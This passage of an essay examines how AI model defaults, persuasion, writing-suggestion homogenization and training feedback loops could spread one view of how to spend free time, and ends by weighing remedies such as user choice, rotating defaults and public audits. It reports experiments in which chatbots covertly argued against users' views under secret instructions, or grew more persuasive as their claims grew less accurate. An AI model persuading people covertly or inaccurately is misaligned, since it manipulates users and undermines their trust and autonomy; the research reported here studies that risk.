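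Gloo has no separate dimension for work or leisure, and Anthropic doesn't report Claude's advice on them separately. Their published results therefore don't show whether a model would tell someone with a secure income and no job to retrain, volunteer, pray or rest.

### What users say they want

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Its report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers the 80,508 people from 159 countries who accepted. The interviewer asked each person what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude then sorted each answer into one main category.

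The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better work, mostly by handing routine tasks to AI. Another 14% wanted to grow or feel better as a person, 11% wanted more time for family, friends and hobbies, and 10% wanted financial independence. Many people first talked about productivity, then turned to other goals when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. Someone who wanted AI to deal with email turned out to want more time with their family. An office worker in Colombia was pleased that working more efficiently had left time to cook with their mother.

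An assistant that acts on the first answer will speed up the emails, and the employer may then send more of them. A desire theorist who cares about what people want for their lives as a whole would give more weight to the second answer. But people like to make a good impression, even on a machine, so few may admit they would spend the extra time watching television.

When asked about their worries, 22% mentioned losing human autonomy, 16% thinking less for themselves, and 12% losing meaning or creative work. One student in Japan felt that even the opinions they had just given weren't their own. About 12% worried that AI is too restricted, which includes being paternalistic, and 11% worried that it is too agreeable. A person can have both complaints if she wants an assistant that will discuss anything and also tell her when she is wrong.

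People without a job are the most relevant group here. They were twice as likely as others to mention emotional support from AI or dependence on it, and twice as likely to describe some experience of dependence. That fits the finding that unemployed people spend more of the day alone. The findings on learning were more encouraging. Nearly half of tradespeople said AI had helped them learn, while only 4% had seen it weaken anyone's thinking. Anthropic found a similar pattern among people who weren't working. Teachers were far more likely to have seen such harm, presumably in their students. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, which is encouraging for anyone who shares Aristotle's hopes for leisure.

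The interviews can't represent the public. Every participant already used Claude and had volunteered to talk to it, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. The interviews are still useful for comparing groups within the sample, such as people with and without jobs, since everyone had much the same interview.

### Whose morality, and does writing it down matter?

Gloo compares the influence of AI models to catechesis, the Christian word for slow teaching that forms people's habits. It argues that models now teach hundreds of millions of people this way, whether or not their developers intend it. The benchmark can't confirm this, because Gloo graded the models' answers, not their effects on readers. But the comparison explains why believers care about models' default answers, since a child can absorb the idea that faith is irrelevant to grief without anyone arguing for it.

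Other critics say Anthropic's language is too vague. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend tying its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would give the terms a source outside the company, but it would not settle how people should spend their time, because the Universal Declaration recognizes both a right to work and a right to rest and leisure.

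*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements, but the company itself decided which changes to adopt. A survey of this size is large enough to detect a rule that most people dislike, but it would include only about one member of a religious group that makes up one in a thousand people.

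Anthropic can likewise revise its constitution whenever it wants. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, starts with how and when the company will amend it. The post divides the constitution's critics into those who find it absurd and those who think it doesn't go far enough.

All these arguments matter less if the documents have little effect on how models behave. Anthropic says its constitution "directly shapes" Claude's behavior, but that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind the Spec, which usually describes behavior up to three months ahead. Training can also teach a model something the Spec forbids, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

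*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test of how closely its models follow the Spec. OpenAI reports that newer models do better and believes that most of the improvement is real, though it judged older models partly by rules it wrote after training them. When a model's behavior doesn't match the Spec, OpenAI sometimes changes the Spec instead of the model, so scores could also rise because the rules have moved closer to what models already do.

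Anthropic's study of values suggests that a written document leaves much about a model's values unsettled. The constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages, yet Anthropic found that they vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose". A company could measure how much such a document matters by training two copies of a model, one with the document and one without, and asking both to plan the same man's free month.

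## How could AI defaults decide which view prevails?

If two copies of a model each planned a free month for the same man, one might suggest joining a choir and the other watching a list of new shows. The difference would matter beyond his own life only if a great many people followed the plans they got. One view of the good life could then spread without anyone being convinced by arguments for it, and without any company setting out to promote it.

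### Inertia

People often stick with the default, the option they get if they do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, comparing those who had to ask for an option with those who got it unless they declined. Making the option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. But the results varied greatly. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation, and someone who asks an AI assistant for a plan is likely to take its answer that way.

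These figures may be too high, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. A default is one kind of "nudge", which changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. In 2022 a review of more than 200 publications put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations, and two teams reanalyzed its data to correct for unpublished studies. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) found an average between −0.01 and 0.08, depending on the method.

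Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) points out that the corrections assume true effects fall symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the observed estimates are positive, an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and nobody reported them. The data would also fit most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot.

The evidence for defaults is better than for most nudges. Szaszi and colleagues, who are skeptical of nudges in general, make an exception for defaults, and Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes them. Defaults probably matter in many settings, but 27 points is a poor forecast of the effect in any particular one.

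The effects of defaults can also fade. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that had begun to enroll new employees in a retirement plan automatically, raise their contributions automatically, or both. Methods like those of the early studies implied that these defaults added 2.6% of income to savings. The estimate fell to 0.6% once the paper accounted for employees who opted out, changed jobs or withdrew the money. Employees without the defaults also caught up, because many decided to save more anyway. In a larger group of firms, 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase and only 29% accepted the third.

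*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports psychological research in which default effects were trivial or absent when people took longer to decide. An AI assistant's default is therefore likely to have less influence on whether someone enters a monastery than on what they do this evening. But people without jobs would make many small choices about how to spend their time, and few would deliberate over each one.

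### Persuasion

An assistant can also give reasons for its suggestions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued about politics with 76,977 British adults. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale in one conversation. A month after talking to one of the models, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

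Conversations can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after a model argued for it. The effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated, so an opinion survey could miss a change in how people spend their time.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested hidden persuasion about a universal basic income. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single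 open conversation moved another group's views by 0.36. For support for a basic income of $1,500 a month, the effects were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

The secret version rarely had a chance to persuade anyone, because it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually in a few sentences. Four in ten participants never saw a mention. People who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded. Participants also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

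This is reassuring about secret campaigns but less so about free time, because people who ask a chatbot how to spend a free month have raised the subject themselves, which few do with basic income. Their situation is closer to another test by Velez and colleagues, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. When it presented social media favorably, people's views of social media improved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites evidence that people resist moral advice when the AI justifies it badly.

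Chatbots may shift moral judgments too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency with those who had judged an act harshly and for strictness with those who had judged it mildly. On a nine-point scale, the harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, the study needs to be repeated with more people, although Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out drift as the explanation. They also measured judgments of short scenarios and did not measure how people live.

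### Homogenization

A writing assistant can pull people toward one culture without arguing for it. In a 2025 experiment at Cornell University, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favorite food and festival. Some had an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions made the Indian participants' essays more like the Americans'. Someone who typed an "S" to write about the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan might be offered Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson.

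Each suggestion was easy to reject, and the Indian participants often corrected the ones they accepted. But correcting took time, so the tool helped them less than it helped the Americans. People whose lives don't fit a model's defaults have to do a little extra work whenever they use it, and some will stop correcting it. A planner that treats Saturday and Sunday as the weekend would likewise be a small nuisance to a woman who wants to keep Friday for prayers.

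A tool that makes users more alike may also benefit each of them. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, writers who could get ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers liked better, so no single writer had a reason to turn the ideas down, but the stories resembled one another more. Both experiments were about writing, and nobody has shown that AI makes the ways people spend their free time more alike.

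### When effort is the exception

Most assistants, like Claude with the shopkeeper's code, complete a task unless the user asks to learn how to do it. This is convenient and usually what people want, but anyone who wants to learn a skill has to ask to be taught, perhaps every day, when the tool could finish the job at once.

The best evidence that this design matters comes from Turkish high schools. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students one of three ways to practice mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the book group on the exam. Both chatbots used the same model, so the harm came from how the ordinary one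 helped.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one, and they weren't significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code.

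Experts may lose skills they already have. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI that spots growths. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

How bad skill loss is depends on the view of the good life. Epicurus would hardly have minded losing the ability to program, while a perfectionist would count it as a loss even if nobody ever needed the skill again. But skill loss also affects which view prevails, because it can make the default harder to leave. Someone who has always let an assistant cook, write and plan for them will find a more strenuous life harder to start at forty than at twenty.

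### Feedback

Companies train models partly on what people write and which answers they like, and earlier models have influenced both. Suppose users slightly prefer plans for a free month that include volunteering. The next model suggests volunteering more often, so more people try it and write about it. The model after that learns from their writing that people spend free months volunteering. Its users may take its suggestions as independent advice, although they partly reflect users' own habits.

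*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop mathematically. In its model, *n* people each estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and from the estimate of an AI, which in turn relies on theirs. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If *nλ*₁*λ*₂ is no more than 1, everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, people count their own opinions again each time the AI repeats them, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 each are enough for this to happen.

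The result depends on people not noticing that the AI's opinion comes from them. They might also trust the AI less as the number of users grows, which would keep the product of trust and number of users from rising. A question about how to live may have no single right answer for a group to miss, but people can still become more confident than their experience justifies.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 software agents, which consulted an AI authority that summarized their opinions. On all four topics, the agents ended up clustered near one extreme. The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in more than 800,000 real ChatGPT conversations from a single year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, though, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.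 When the researchers followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures showed a clear decline. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it is too mixed to show that a feedback loop caused the changes.

### A simple model of shares

A simple hypothetical model illustrates how these influences could add up. Suppose half of a population lives by view A and half by view B, and A is the default of the assistants everyone uses. Each year, a share *a* of the people who live by B switch to A, and a share *b* of those who live by A switch to B. If A's share of the population is *s* this year, it will be *s* + *a*(1 − *s*) − *bs* next year.

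With *a* at 2% and *b* at 1%, view A gains one percentage point and loses half a point in the first year, so it ends the year with 50.5%. Its gains then shrink as fewer people remain outside it, and its losses grow as more people hold it. The share settles where gains and losses are equal, at *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is two thirds.

| Adopt the default view each year | Leave it each year | Share after 25 years | Long-run share |
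|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 1% | 59% | 67% |
| 4% | 1% | 72% | 80% |
| 2% | 0.25% | 67% | 89% |
| 2% | Nobody | 70% | 100% |

In the long run, the share of people who hold the default view depends only on how fast people adopt it relative to how fast they leave it. Cutting the leaving rate to a quarter has the same final effect as quadrupling the adoption rate. A company could therefore make its assistant less persuasive and still see one view come to dominate, if people who had followed the default for years found it hard to live any other way.

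Feedback would strengthen the default. Suppose the share of non-holders who adopt view A each year is proportional to the share of people who already hold it, so that it is 2% when half of people hold A and approaches 4% as everyone does. A's long-run share is then 75% instead of 67%.

Nobody has measured these rates for views of the good life. Real people also hold more than two views, mix them, and raise children. In the retirement plans, most employees had rejected the automatic increase by the first date. The rates in the table are lower because people change a savings rate more easily than a way of life, and a saver who opts out doesn't have to learn anything new.

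### Forces for diversity

Competition between AI companies could preserve several views if their assistants differ and people switch between them. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on switching search engines with 2,354 internet users, nearly all of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% of the Google users moved to Bing, Google's main rival. The researchers offered another group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later.

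Among the people who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. So a default can keep people using a product they don't prefer, and it can also change what they prefer. An assistant may be harder to leave than a search engine, because it has learned about its user over years. Velez and colleagues made switching easier in their experiment by asking participants to bring a summary written by their old assistant. If companies made that easy, competition would better protect the diversity of views.

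User settings help people who know what they want and remember to say so, while families and congregations also reach people who don't. If a grandmother expects everyone for dinner on Friday, an assistant's default is unlikely to keep the family away, and a young man who studies the Torah all day has teachers who will notice if he stops.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, go further and decide together which tools to allow. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has its own rules, which members reaffirm before communion twice a year. Many districts have kept telephones out of the house but allowed one in a shed that neighbors share, so a farmer can call the vet without having calls interrupt supper. Such a district could accept an AI that does the accounts and refuse one that plans people's evenings.

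This solves a problem that individuals can't solve alone, since one family that gives up the telephone only cuts itself off. It seems to work, because roughly 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. But the Amish preserve their way of life, and with it some of the wider society's diversity, partly by making it hard to leave. Formal schooling usually ends after eighth grade, and members who leave after baptism may face shunning.

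### Lock-in and inheritance

Lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes very hard to displace. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares present values to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. He describes how Confucianism, once one of many rival schools in China, became the official philosophy and kept its influence for some two thousand years. He fears that AI could preserve values for much longer. Software can be copied exactly and run indefinitely, so a ruler or a company could build AI systems that keep promoting its values unchanged.

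One reply is that people have always inherited values. No child chooses what her parents tell her about work, and Weber thought the Puritan sense of duty had outlived the faith that produced it. A girl who learns from an assistant that free time is for self-improvement is in much the same position as one who learns it from her grandfather. People also want some values to last, such as the rejection of slavery.

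The reply is right that influence alone isn't the problem. But parents disagree with one another, so children can compare what they learned with what their friends learned. Parents also die, and their children can then drop a rule that nobody is left to enforce. MacAskill's worry applies to a world that has lost both protections, which is closest to the last row of the table. The evidence on today's assistants doesn't show that they are leading to such a world. Even a view held by 89% of the population would have rivals, and people could still abandon it.

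### Remedies

**Asking users to choose** is the simplest remedy, and it respects people who already have a goal. But the search experiment suggests that asking alone would change little, because people mostly choose what they know. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. They propose letting people use the less familiar engine first and asking them later, which they estimate would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off. An assistant could similarly ask again after a month of experiments, though some ways of life take longer to judge.

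**Rotating defaults** would give different users different starting points, or change them over time. In the simple model, if views A and B alternated as the default, each would keep a share near half. Rotation would also let researchers compare groups that got different advice. But some people would get a default that suits them badly and never change it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing everyone's default would cost users an average of $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch. Someone would also have to decide which views to include, and few parents would want their child's assistant to be randomly assigned hedonism.

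**Community-made models**, which Laukkonen and colleagues favor, would also spread oversight among many legitimate centers instead of concentrating it in a single "moral chokepoint". They are the best protection for ways of life that a general assistant serves badly, and the Amish show that communities can make good decisions about technology. Members with doubts would be safer if they could consult another assistant in private.

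**Public audits** would show people what the defaults are, though they wouldn't change them. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly. Auditors could ask every major assistant to plan a free month, thousands of times and in many languages, and publish how often each suggests retraining, volunteering, prayer or rest. They would also need to test long conversations, since an assistant may answer a stranger differently from a user it has known for years. An audit can't determine the right mix, but with data from companies it could measure how many people change their settings or move to another assistant, and how long it takes them. If the model is right, those figures matter as much as anything the assistants recommend.
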